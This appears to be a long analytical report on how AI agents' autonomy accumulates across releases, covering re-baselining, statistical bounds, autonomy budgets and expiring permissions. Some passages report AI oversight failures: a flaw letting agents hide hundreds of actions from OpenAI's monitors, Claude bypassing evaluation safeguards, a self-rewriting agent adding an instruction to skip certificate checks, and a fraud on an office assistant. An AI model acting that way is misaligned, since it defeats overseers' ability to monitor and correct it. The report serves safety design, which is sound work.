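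Tesla's two recalls show the difference between removing a feature and narrowing it. The rolling stop let cars in a test programme roll slowly through stop signs at some junctions. This was illegal, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) persuaded Tesla to disable it through a recall. Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, was a much more established feature. NHTSA had found that Tesla did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla responded with a software update that added warnings and checks. Four months later, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. The agency noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it, so narrowing a feature in this way may change little.

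The change to unattended Claude Code runs is the clearest case of an autonomy feature in a released product going from on by default to opt-in, but it affected only certain customers.

Withdrawing auto mode from everyone would be technically simple. Anthropic can turn it off from its own servers, and new sessions then start in Manual mode. When an administrator disables it, sessions that are already running now lose it too, whereas in earlier versions they kept it until they ended. If companies rarely use such switches, it is mostly because of their users.

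### Why features stay

People rearrange their work around a feature. The engineer who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. could not have done this if it had stopped to ask for approval at 10:15. Suppose a company schedules a Claude Code job every night and Anthropic switches auto mode off. Someone at the keyboard would only have to answer a few extra prompts, but with nobody there to approve the job's actions, the company would find unfinished work in the morning. Withdrawal therefore becomes more disruptive as people leave more tasks unattended, even if the feature has not changed.

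Developers know this and usually offer customers a replacement. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire its Assistants API, a service for building agents, but only after its successor had all the same features. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches New Tools for Building AI Agents* gives mid-2026 as the target date. This is considerate to customers, but it also means that a service can disappear while all the autonomy it offered carries over to its successor.

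Many Claude Code users have also accumulated broad rules that let commands run without a prompt, and these rules apply again when the user switches from auto mode to Manual mode. For these users, withdrawing auto mode would remove the automated check without restoring the original product's step-by-step approval. Commands would run under rules that the users may have written months earlier.

Some people prefer whatever they already have. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this tendency in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They asked people to make hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance, and found that people chose an option more often when the question presented it as the existing arrangement. They found the same tendency in real choices at Harvard, where longer-serving employees were less likely than new ones to pick a recently introduced health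 plan. Keeping an existing option can be rational if switching takes effort, but effort cannot explain the hypothetical choices, where switching took none.

A survey of Californian electricity customers gives an idea of the size of the effect. Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo (1991) offered households different combinations of reliability and price. One group was used to a reliable supply and the other to frequent power cuts. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred what they already had. Fewer than 6% of each group wanted the other's service level, although the price would have changed by 30% to match.

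Status quo bias favours any default. It helped keep permission prompts in place until August 2026, and it has helped keep auto mode in place since then. It explains why few users switch back to prompts on their own, but it is a weaker explanation of why developers do not reverse a default, because most users would probably accept the new setting just as they accepted the last one. The August 2025 protest over GPT-4o came from people who had lost an option altogether, rather than from people whose default had changed.

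Competition gives developers a stronger reason to hesitate before withdrawing autonomy. A customer who dislikes the return of permission prompts can move to another company's agent, and by July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered automated approval. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasts that change with OpenAI's decision to delay Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. He thought research teams would practically have to move into the data centres.

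Events since then count partly against this view. Anthropic restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations in early October, and OpenAI announced its own policy for training two weeks later. OpenAI had already been using an offline copy of the web in September, so it was not just following a competitor. Still, two rivals accepted similar restrictions on their own work within a few weeks. But neither gave up much that customers could see, and there is no comparable case of competing developers withdrawing an autonomy feature from their products.

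People may also lose the skill to do the work without the feature. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI help at four Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only about three months before the system's introduction and three months after.

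Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. Supervising an AI agent depends much more on this second kind of skill, because a person has to know what the agent is working on and notice when something does not fit. Nobody appears to have measured whether users of auto mode become worse at this.

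A feature can look safe even as its performance declines if the alternative also gets worse. Suppose an automated check stops 70% of harmful actions when it launches, and attentive users would stop 60%. Two years later, the check stops only 50% because attackers have learned its weaknesses, but users are so out of practice that they would stop only 20%. A company that compares the check with users as they are now will keep it. If the company had used the original 60% as its standard, it would have acted when the check fell below that level.

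Switching the check off at that point would still let more harmful actions through. The company would first have to rebuild the alternative, for example by writing clearer prompts and asking about fewer actions. This takes time, which is one reason to keep a working manual process while the automated one is still performing well. A decision not to withdraw can therefore be correct even when it results from an earlier mistake.

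### Narrowing, and how access returns

Narrowing an AI's autonomy is often enough. The fraud against the office assistant depended on a payment going through without a person's approval. Requiring approval for new bank details would probably have stopped it while leaving most of the forty overnight actions to the automated check. Users would keep nearly all of the convenience, so the company would face far less resistance than if it restored every approval prompt.

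OpenAI took this approach with Astra. A small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got full access to its hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Everyone else got a more restricted version with extra monitoring. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task ends, so stoppages most affect customers whose agents run unattended.

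A narrower boundary still has to hold, though, because OpenAI's training systems need some outside connections, for example for logging and authentication. When OpenAI had its own agents attack these services, they found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws and tightened the network limits. Monitoring can also fail. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

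Limits also tend to loosen after an incident. OpenAI made the first safeguards on its long-horizon model deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt less. It expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and it plans to widen access. Each relaxation may be sensible, since a monitor shouldn't keep stopping legitimate work. But these relaxations are again a series of small increases in autonomy, and a reviewer who compares each one only with the restricted version just before it could approve a return to the conditions that led to the pause.

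A company can guard against this by stating in advance what must be true before it lifts a limit. Anthropic did so for the teams it reassigned. OpenAI now also requires evidence from attacks by its own agents, using large amounts of computing power, before work on its training runs can proceed, according to the statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The conditions for restoring live internet access are vaguer. OpenAI will keep access off until it considers its safeguards adequate, and Anthropic will keep its restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, as The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the cases it had already found, but it used those same cases to test the tools.

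## Re-baselining: reviewing the whole system against a fixed reference

To re-baseline an AI agent, a developer reassesses the whole current system, measures how much it has changed since an earlier version, and records it as the new reference version. Reviewers who did this after an incident would notice if a series of small relaxations had brought back the conditions that caused the incident.

### How a review would work

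Suppose the company that sells the office assistant carries out its first review of this kind just after releasing version 5.

1. The team chooses a reference version. It picks version 1 and gets it running again with the original model, instructions, tools and settings.
2. It lists every difference since then. The list includes the four releases, but also changes that nobody released, such as folders that customers have connected. For each earlier approval, the team writes down which safeguard the reviewers relied on. Here it would find that three approvals depended on a permission prompt that no longer exists.
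3. It tests the whole present system, with the features customers use switched on and with months of stored notes in memory. The tests count outcomes, such as fraudulent payments per 1,000 attempts, so version 1 gets a score too. Its score is zero, because it cannot pay anyone.
4. It decides, using limits it wrote down before the tests. If version 5 makes 12 fraudulent payments per 1,000 attempts and the limit is 5, the company has to narrow or withdraw something.
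5. It records the new reference together with its distance from the old one. If a prompt for new bank details cuts the figure to 3, the record should say "3 per 1,000, up from 0 in version 1".

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that evidence for one configuration cannot be assumed to hold after a material change. It adds that components can pass verification separately and still fail together because their assumptions conflict. Testing only the changed parts would take less work, but it could miss these failures.

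An old reference can also reveal a fault that recent versions share. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on agents that rewrite themselves. Some test tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for, which led an agent to add a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further development on clean ones. A reviewer who compared two of these later versions might have found no difference, but comparing either with a version from before the faulty tasks would have shown the added instruction.

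### When to start a review

A fixed schedule, such as Anthropic's former six-month rule or the five-yearly hazard analysis at US chemical plants, is the hardest review trigger to evade, but it doesn't depend on how much has changed. Counting changes solves that problem, for example by requiring a full review after every third increase in autonomy. But staff then have to recognise each increase, and some look like bug fixes, such as the change that let unattended Claude Code runs continue after repeated blocks. A company could also combine three increases in one release and count them as one.

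The most relevant trigger for a full review is a measured difference from the reference. The company could run a small set of tests on every release and start the review once the results have moved by a set amount. But a small set of tests misses small changes, and a change in who approves actions may not affect the scores.

Even if the company reviews the system as soon as any of the three triggers is met, a release that weakens a safeguard may not trigger a review. If the office assistant gets a release every two months, version 4 brings the third increase and completes six months, so the company holds its review then. Version 5 removes the permission prompt two months later, but it counts as only the first increase of the next cycle and doesn't trigger another review. The company should also start a review whenever a release weakens a safeguard that earlier approvals relied on.

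### Replacing the reference

If the company keeps replacing the reference with its latest version, small losses can compound again, as in the example where ten increases of 10% multiplied the risk by 2.6. Lonkar proposes a way to replace the reference without losing track of the total. The proposal is for agents that generate their own updates, but it could also apply to updates that people write.

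The developer freezes an update and sets all the margins before testing it on fresh tasks that played no part in building it. The update must beat the current version on a main objective and fall no more than a set tolerance, ε, below a fixed reference on any protected ability. It must also pass every mandatory check, such as those on tool permissions, regardless of its other scores.

For the two comparisons, the developer must be statistically confident that the true difference meets the margin, so a good average is not enough. If the result is inconclusive, the current version stays. An update that passes runs with limited users or permissions before it becomes permanent.

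To replace the reference itself, the developer must run a bridge test, which compares the proposed reference with the old one on the same protected abilities. Each replacement k has its own tolerance, ρ_k. Let Q be the true score on one protected ability, A the current version, and A_0 to A_K the successive references. The total change since the beginning is then

Q(A) − Q(A_0) = [Q(A) − Q(A_K)] + [Q(A_K) − Q(A_(K−1))] + … + [Q(A_1) − Q(A_0)].

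The intermediate scores cancel, so the two sides are equal. The first bracket is at least −ε, and each of the others is at least minus the tolerance of its bridge test. The total loss is therefore at most ε plus the sum of the bridge tolerances. Lonkar's guarantee holds across all the tests together at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

Suppose the original office assistant refuses 95% of fraudulent requests. The company allows the current version to be up to 2 percentage points worse than its reference, and each new reference to be up to 1 point worse than the last. After three replacements, the reference could have fallen to 92% and the current version to 90%, a maximum total loss of 5 points. If the company had let any version within the 2-point tolerance become the new reference, the loss after three replacements could have reached 8 points.

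The bound shows the total loss allowed but does not cap it, since 20 replacements at 1 point each would allow a loss of 22 points. The company could shrink the tolerances, allowing 1 point for the first replacement, half a point for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. These tolerances add up to less than 2 points however many replacements there are, so the total loss would stay below 4 points. But halving a tolerance roughly quadruples the number of test tasks needed to show that an equally good version meets it.

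The theorem's guarantee also covers only abilities the developer measures. An assistant could maintain every score and still gain a payment tool. To cover autonomy, the company could protect a figure such as the share of outgoing actions that a person approved. Version 5 would fail immediately, and the company would have to argue openly for a lower standard.

### What the tests cost, and what the simulation leaves open

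Lonkar's method needs very large samples. If an update's true result is 0.10 better than the required margin, on a scale from 0 to 1, a developer needs 84,564 comparisons to pass it reliably in the first decision on a single ability. In each comparison, both versions do the same task. The hundredth decision needs 231,929 comparisons because later decisions get a smaller share of the total allowance for error.

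Of the first 84,564 comparisons, 67,651 are used to measure how far an automated grader's scores differ from those of a more reliable procedure, such as human judges. At five minutes each, these would take a person about 5,600 hours. With the example's 2-point tolerance, a version exactly as good as the reference would need about 2.1 million comparisons, because the number grows with the inverse square of the difference. These are cautious worst-case figures, and a more efficient statistical method could reduce them.

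Lonkar tested the acceptance rule only in the simulation described earlier, not on a real agent. Correcting for an overgenerous grader kept out every harmful update. With samples of 5,000, the corrected rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, but with samples of 20,000 it accepted all of the good ones.

The correction worked only when the tasks used to check the grader were representative. In another run, the grader overrated updates by 0.25 in the real test but by only 0.05 in the sample used to check it. In each of the 3,000 series, at least one harmful update then passed, even with samples of 100,000.

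None of the simulated updates damaged a protected ability, and the reference never changed. The simulation therefore supports the correction for generous grading, but only the proof supports using bridge tests. Nobody has yet shown that a company could run them on a real product at a reasonable cost.

### Whether old logs can replace new tests

Developers may be able to use existing logs of their agents' actions to assess a change without running many new tests. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible. In their main experiments, a second model scores the risk of each action, and a rule called a gate decides what to do with risky ones. They replay each recorded run under a proposed gate, up to the first action that the new gate would treat differently.

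If there is no such action, the recorded outcome still holds. If the new gate would have ended the run at that point, only the harm before it still counts, so the log has to show when the harm happened. In one test, Zhao and colleagues could certify a limit on harm as low as 6.4% of runs with this information, compared with 15.9% without it.

A gate may instead refuse the action and let the agent try something else, as Claude Code's auto mode usually does. The old log cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the logged action was never refused.

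Zhao and colleagues tested two such gates on 7,200 recorded runs of an agent carrying out shell commands in a sandbox. They counted a run as harmful if the agent broke a sandbox rule, and would approve a gate only if they could show that at most 25% of runs were harmful and at least 37% of tasks succeeded. The stricter gate, gate 2, first blocked an action in 41% of runs, compared with 14% for gate 1.

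| Share of runs with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range possible from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Result with the gate actually running | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

Both ranges from the log include 25%, so 7,200 runs were not enough to decide about either gate. Zhao and colleagues then restored the sandbox to its state just before each blocked action and ran only the rest of the task. This led to the right decision on both gates and used about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide reliably. The comparison excludes the agent calls used to produce the original log.

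Old logs have a serious limitation when used to assess increases in autonomy. They are most useful for assessing a stricter rule, which stops the agent earlier. A looser rule lets the agent continue where the old one stopped it, and the log doesn't show what would have happened next. For example, version 4 of the office assistant would have recorded the actions that users refused, but not what would have happened if version 5 had allowed them.

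Logs are even less useful after a company changes models. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs, it reproduced none of 99 runs, whereas the old model reproduced all of them. The company therefore has to rerun the tests from the start, so it should save the tasks and starting conditions as well as the results.

Starting conditions can greatly affect test results. In a test where one agent took over another's unfinished work, harm occurred in 11.5% of live runs, compared with 17.8% when the second agent started in a clean workspace. The clean start made this agent look more dangerous, but it could make another agent look safer. All these experiments used models from one family, and the agents were not trying to evade oversight.

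### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear power plants

The nuclear industry has long conducted reviews of this kind. Many countries require a periodic safety review of each plant, typically every ten years, in addition to the usual review of each modification. The International Atomic Energy Agency published guidance on these reviews in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) and is now revising it. The draft revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, gives the possible cumulative effect of modifications as one reason for the ten-year interval.

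The draft divides the review into 14 areas, including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, ageing, hazards, operating experience, human factors and emergency planning. The operator agrees the scope and standards with the regulator in advance, reviews each area, and then makes a global assessment of the connections between areas and the combined effects of the findings. The review ends with a plan of improvements. The process should take no more than three years. A company with weekly releases would make more than 150 changes in that time.

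Some of what Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks of operators would be equally useful for AI agents. Under its *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), operators should consider the cumulative impact of changes in staffing and organisation, and any recommendations from earlier reviews that they have not carried out. Staff who work at the facility should take part in the review. The review must also check that the safety documents describe the plant as it is, which the safety report at Grangemouth did not.

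These reviews use more than one reference. EPRI's *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*, from an industry research institute, says the goals of a review include confirming that a plant is as safe as originally intended and comparing it with modern standards. A plant could be as safe as intended but fall short of modern standards because they have risen. An AI company could likewise compare its agent with version 1, and the agent's safeguards with the best now available.

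The United States does not require periodic reviews. According to EPRI, the US regulator compared them with its own continuous oversight and concluded that continuous oversight achieves the same goals. The regulator was judging its own system, but the IAEA draft also accepts continuous programmes if they have enough scope, frequency, depth and rigour. Such programmes let operators make improvements as they go instead of saving them for one large project.

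There is little evidence on whether periodic reviews are worth their cost. In *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, a study commissioned by the regulator, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) evaluated British nuclear safety regulation as a whole. They judged its safety achievement very valuable but said it "cannot be sensibly monetised". Despite persistent questioning, they found only one cost-benefit analysis, for a vent on a new reactor design, and it had not been important to the decision. They also found that a rigid approach to compliance had contributed to slow progress in decommissioning Sellafield, where some old facilities are very hazardous. A demanding review can therefore delay work that would reduce risk. The long use of periodic reviews shows that they are practical for large plants, but it doesn't show how many accidents they have prevented.

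### Weekly releases

A company that updates its agent every week cannot fully review each release. It could keep ordinary marginal reviews for single releases and hold a full review every six months, covering about 26 releases. If version 1 failed in 1% of tasks, checking twice a year that the failure rate has not doubled since then would take about 4,800 runs a year, using the figures from the section on arithmetic. Checking every weekly release for a one-tenth increase in the rate would take more than 12 million runs a year.

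Staff time may be a tighter constraint. Anthropic found that a three-month cycle left too little time for thorough testing, and even a coarse check needs people to list the differences and judge the results. Risk can also rise between reviews, so the company needs the extra trigger for weakened safeguards.

### References and tests that no longer fit

A reference can become irrelevant when people use the product for something new. If the company starts selling the office assistant for recruitment, it cannot use version 1's record on payments to judge whether the assistant treats applicants fairly. It also cannot add the new results to the old chain of bridge tests, because Lonkar's bound requires the same measure and the same mix of tasks throughout. The company needs a second reference for recruitment, such as an assistant that asks the recruiter before every action. It should keep the first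 reference as long as customers use the assistant for payments.

A new model causes less difficulty, because tests that count outcomes do not depend on how the agent produces them. But the bridge test requires both models to be available at the same time, so if a supplier announces a retirement date for the old model, the company should run the test before then.

Tests can also become too easy. If versions 5 and 9 both score 100%, the company cannot tell from the results which is safer. Tasks written for version 1 also will not cover overnight work. But replacing the tests outright would break the comparison. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system's evaluation criteria change, higher scores may reflect the new measure rather than better performance. To avoid this, the company can run both the old and new tests on the reference and current versions for one review.

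### Using a new reference to hide old losses

A company under commercial pressure could choose a new reference because the old one makes its product look bad. The US nuclear regulator guards against a similar move by evaluating changes to a plant's safety analysis the same way it evaluates changes to the plant's equipment.

An AI company could apply the same principle by having someone outside the product team approve each new reference. Lonkar also numbers all tests of updates and references in a single sequence, which the developer may not restart after a rejection. This prevents a team from repeating a failed test with a new error allowance each time until it passes by luck. The original results should stay in the record, so that anyone who reads that version 9 has lost 1 point since version 7 can also see that it has lost 5 since version 1.

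## Autonomy budgets and expiring permissions

Full reviews take time, and an agent may change many times between them. Two simpler rules could limit the cumulative effect of those changes. An autonomy budget caps the total autonomy or risk that successive changes may add. A sunset clause makes a permission expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Researchers have proposed versions of both for AI agents, but no AI developer appears to have published a cap on the total autonomy or risk its releases may add, or an expiry date for the autonomy they grant.

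### Budgets for one task and budgets for a product

Most of the proposed budgets cover a single task or session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage cloud software, gives each agent and session a budget for tool calls, changes, spending and the amount of text the model processes. Claude Code formerly had a similar limit of 200 subagents per session. Such budgets can stop a runaway agent, but they reset each session and do not account for what a new release adds. If version 4 of the office assistant adds a payment tool, a budget of 100 tool calls now allows 100 payment requests.

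In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) proposes an "Agentic Autonomy Budget" for programming agents. Each task uses up money, tolerance for risk and human attention, and the company picks the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting a weighted penalty for all three. Bhati presents this as an idea to test and does not claim that any company has built the whole system.

Even within one task, a budget may not limit total risk. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) adds up the cost of an agent's actions but caps risk separately for each action. A hundred actions, each just below the risk limit, would all pass if their total cost stayed within the budget.

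In *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military agents, the agent does keep a running total. Every tool call gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard its effects are to undo, and when the total reaches the limit, a person must authorise the agent again. If an email to an outsider scored 0.2, a payment scored 0.8 and the limit were 5, the office assistant could send 25 emails or make 6 payments before needing new authorisation.

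A limit on the number of steps can also follow from a tolerance for risk. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the largest number of steps, K, that keeps the chance of an incident within a tolerance, ε:

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

Here e is the chance that a given step causes an incident, and h is the chance that the run ends at that step for any reason, including an incident or a finished task. If e is 0.01%, h is 1% and the company tolerates an incident in 0.5% of runs, the agent may take 68 steps. If a new tool doubles e and leaves h unchanged, the limit falls to 28 steps. The formula assumes that both chances stay constant during a run, and the company would have to estimate them again after each release.

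Zhang and Zhang's design comes closest to a ceiling that lasts across releases. An agent can earn more authority over time, but a fixed ceiling limits the effects it can ever have. Feng and colleagues suggest using autonomy certificates to help assess risk and design safety frameworks. A certificate could also set a coarse ceiling by stating the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, though the agent could still gain many permissions without changing level.

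### What a budget could count

The choice of unit determines which releases use up the budget. The table applies five possible units to the office assistant.

| Unit | Memory | Background execution | Wider tools | Auto-approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and data within reach | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hours of unattended work | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Money the agent can pay out | No | No | Yes | No |
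| Irreversible actions that no person approved | No | No | No | Yes |
| Estimated risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Estimated risk is the only unit that reflects all four releases, but it is also the hardest to measure. The other units are easy to count, but none of them accounts for memory. A company could set a separate limit for each unit, so that it wouldn't have to decide how many unattended hours are equivalent to one payment tool. Separate limits would still miss risky combinations in which every count stays below its limit.

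### AgentRiskBOM as a record of what has changed

Whatever the unit, the company needs a record of what each version can do. AgentRiskBOM, a format that Dutta and Moharir published in June 2026, uses one file for each version. It is named after the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. The file covers the agent's owner, model, instructions, tools, memory, autonomy level, approval rules and logs.

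Dutta and Moharir's comparison program identified 33 artificial changes, including new tools, longer-lasting memory, higher autonomy levels, disabled logs and removed approval steps. It could therefore flag the assistant's memory, wider range of tools and auto-approval, but it might miss background execution if the developer did not record it as a higher level of autonomy.

AgentRiskBOM's risk scores have had much less validation. Dutta and Moharir compared them with scores from a second formula they wrote, which used different weights. The two formulas ranked the 13 agents in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order). But the two scores fell in the same risk band, out of five, for only 6 agents (46%). Dutta and Moharir did not compare the scores with human reviewers' judgements or real incidents, so the correlation shows only that their two formulas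 partly agree.

A budget requires a reliable measure of how much risk each change adds, while a ranking is enough to decide which agent to review first. If a company refused any release that moved an agent into a higher risk band, the choice of scoring formula could determine whether a release was approved. AgentRiskBOM flags increases but sets no ceiling, and Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to set priorities and detect changes, not to certify agents automatically.

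### How small changes use up a nuclear plant's margin

The limits on core damage described in the section on arithmetic come from the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (2018). Suppose a plant's estimated total is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, half the limit of 1 in 10,000. Fifty changes that each add just under 1 in a million, an increase the guide treats as very small, would use up nearly all of the remainder. So would five changes that each add just under 1 in 100,000. The guide also sets limits, each ten times lower, for large early releases of radioactive material.

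The fifty-first very small change would not automatically fail, because the NRC does not require a calculation of the total for changes of that size. The guide also describes all its numerical boundaries as indicative. As an operator approaches them, the NRC examines the request more closely and expects the operator to address the cumulative effect of earlier changes, the trend in risk, and whether a smaller increase would be practical. The budget therefore works partly by making each further change harder to justify.

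The NRC's draft principle (1997) required both the proposed increases and their cumulative effect to be small. The corresponding principle in the 2018 guide requires only the increases to be small, and a separate passage asks decision-makers to track and consider the cumulative effect. Tracking the total does not give reviewers a threshold for refusing an increase.

The guide also leaves out changes that operators may make without the NRC's approval. In June 2026 the NRC issued another guide that lets operators use a risk-based method to evaluate these changes (Federal Register, 2026). An AI company would have a similar gap if its budget covered major releases but not new default settings or permissions granted by users.

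### Error budgets and privacy budgets

Software companies already use budgets to decide when to release updates. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) popularised the error budget, the amount of failure a reliability target allows. A service that should work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a faulty release causes 30 minutes of downtime, 13 remain. Once the budget runs out, the team stops ordinary releases and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

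Data analysts use a privacy budget when they publish statistics about people using differential privacy. They add random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about any one person. Each answer still causes some privacy loss, and the total loss is at most the sum of the separate losses. Ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each therefore use up a budget of 1. Mathematicians have proved that this limit holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

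Both budgets need a unit that people can add up, and autonomy has none. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the problem of combining limits on time, computing and risk as unsolved. Bhati's weights would allow a single total, but the company chooses them and could adjust them to make room for a release. Features also interact. In the earlier formula for expected harm, auto-approval added far more if it came last than if it came first, so it doesn't use up a fixed number of item-days.

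An autonomy budget also recovers differently from an error budget. Last month's downtime eventually drops out of the error budget, but a payment tool added last month still counts against the autonomy budget. The company gets room back only by removing autonomy or adding a safeguard.

### A budget for the office assistant

If features multiply one another's effects, the company can count doublings of expected harm instead of item-days. Auto-approval then uses one doubling whenever it is released. In the earlier example, version 1 caused 10 item-days of harm a year and each of the four releases doubled the total. If the company had set a ceiling of 80 item-days before version 2, its budget would have been three doublings, which memory, background execution and wider tools would use up. Auto-approval would raise the total to 160, so the company would have to give something up to add it and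 stay under the ceiling.

| What the company gives up for auto-approval | Expected harm in item-days a year | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | No |
| Memory | 80 | Yes |
| Background execution | 80 | Yes |
| Wider tools | 80 | Yes |
| Automatic approval of outside email and payments to new accounts | 96 | No |
| The same, and notes that last longer than a month | 72 | Yes |

The fifth row assumes that keeping the permission prompt for these actions reduces the share of uncaught harmful attempts from 20% to 12%. The last row also assumes that deleting old notes shortens the average harm from 4 days to 3. With these two concessions, the company could have all four features in a limited form. The budget would also have led it to compare auto-approval with what it had already approved.

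Counting doublings does not work for a change that makes a new kind of harm possible. Version 1 could not pay anyone, so it made zero fraudulent payments, and an increase from zero cannot be measured in doublings. The company would therefore also need a list of combinations it does not allow, such as Willison's lethal trifecta. The method also depends on accurate estimates. If the automated check let through twice as many harmful actions as the company assumed, the true figure in the last row would be up to 144, and the release would exceed the ceiling without anyone noticing.

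### Gaming the count and blocking safer changes

A team that needs more room in its autonomy budget may find it easier to lower the measured total than to reduce the product's actual autonomy. If the company counts tools, the team can merge five of them into one that runs any command. If it counts unattended hours per session, the team can split an overnight run into several sessions. The team might also offset a risky feature by removing one that nobody uses.

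Under the NRC's guide, operators who combine several changes in one request should evaluate each change separately and all of them together. They should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events with improvements that matter only in unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The combination should also create no significant new sequence of events that leads to an accident. An AI company could similarly count the removal of a feature as a reduction in risk only if customers actually use that feature. In *The Controllability Trap*, developers build the count, procurement agencies check the scores, and commanders set the limit. A similar division in a company would keep the product team from both scoring its own release and setting its own limit.

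A poorly chosen unit can also block a change that makes the product safer. If the company counts actions that no person approved, an automated check uses up much of the budget, yet in Anthropic's tester study, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. A budget based on estimated harm would give a team credit for a better check. But Rasmussen's theory of drift suggests that teams would soon use that credit for wider permissions. To keep some of the extra safety, the company could let a team use only half of each credit. It should also exempt urgent security fixes, so that teams can fix known flaws even when the budget is exhausted.

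### Permissions that expire

A budget gives nobody a reason to review an old permission while the total stays under the ceiling. An expiry date does, but few AI agent systems seem to have one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that only 72 dealt with the agent's authority. Many mechanisms could grant or check a permission, but almost none could withdraw it as circumstances changed or let it expire.

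Several designs now include expiry. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every permission has a finite lifetime, and an agent that passes one on to another agent can shorten that lifetime but not extend it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes two levels of authorisation for agents that run on a schedule. The owner signs a long-term authorisation with a maximum scope and a firm end date, but it cannot be used on its own to take any action. Before each run, the software loads the current rules and issues a short-lived permission for that run. If the office assistant sorted the mailbox every night under such a scheme, credentials stolen from Monday's run would have expired by Tuesday.

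A permission can also end when the work that required it is done. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pass a new setting from one program file to another. The agent begins with access to the first file and its test. When it needs the second file, it can request access under an existing rule, but it cannot write a new rule. Once it has finished that part of the task, it loses access to the second file.

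*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each permission specify when it expires, as well as the resource, the allowed operation and any limits on amounts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for continuous checks and automatic withdrawal of permissions. Both papers mainly propose designs and give little attention to how people would behave when asked to renew hundreds of permissions.

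### Android's automatic reset

Phones use expiring permissions on a much larger scale. Android 11, released in 2020, can withdraw permissions from apps that people have stopped using. According to 9to5Google, this happens after at least three months without use and covers location, camera, contacts, files, microphone and phone. Google announced in the Android Developers Blog (2021) that it would extend the feature to "billions more devices" from December 2021. Users can exempt an app (The Register, *Google extends right-to-be-forgotten to app permissions on older Android devices*, 2021). They can also grant one-time access to location, microphone or camera by choosing "Only this time" (Android Developers).

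The reset shows that automatic expiry is practical at very large scale. The permission lapses without a prompt to keep it, so people don't renew it out of habit. If someone returns to the app, it has to request the permission again. Few people are likely to object, since they had not opened the app for months.

The same rule would suit an AI agent's dormant permissions, such as access to a folder for a project that ended in spring. But it would do little about the permissions that matter most for cumulative risk, because an assistant that pays invoices every night never meets the condition for a reset. An agent that works in the background might also keep a permission active after its user has forgotten it. The developer should therefore measure disuse from the last time a person relied on the permission, rather than the last time the agent used it.

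### Sunset clauses and renewal by habit

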